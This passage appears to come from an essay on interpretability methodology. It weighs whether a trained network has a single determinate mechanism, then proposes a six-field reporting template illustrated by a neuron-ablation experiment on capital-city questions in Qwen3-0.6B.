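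None of these tests directly addresses whether a network has a single determinate mechanism. A compiled network has one because someone wrote its program, but that isn't evidence that a naturally trained network has one of the same kind. When methods keep disagreeing about an ordinary model, the methods may be poor, or there may be no single fact for them to find. Campbell and Fiske's third explanation, that the trait is not a single thing, is close to what a Dennettian would say. If methods with unrelated errors repeatedly agree, it is less plausible that there is nothing to find. But two different descriptions of a network could each pass every test, and a realist and a Dennettian would still disagree about whether one of them must be the true one.

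Researchers can make findings much easier to compare by stating six things each time. The example uses Yavuz's experiment on questions about capital cities.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | Which of two letters answers a question about a capital city |
| Method | Set 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero and measure the fall in the answer margin |
| Settings | Neurons chosen by the effect of setting them to zero; averages and values from other questions also tried |
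| Distribution | Ten questions about capital cities, then ten new ones |
| Controls | 12 random neurons; values from questions with the same correct letter and with the other one |
| Rival explanations tested | The neurons carry information about the particular city (not supported); the margin depends on a nearly constant signal (supported) |

When two groups report different results, they should start by comparing the first and fourth rows. If they studied different properties or kinds of input, both may be right. If those rows match, they should next look for the cause in the settings and controls.
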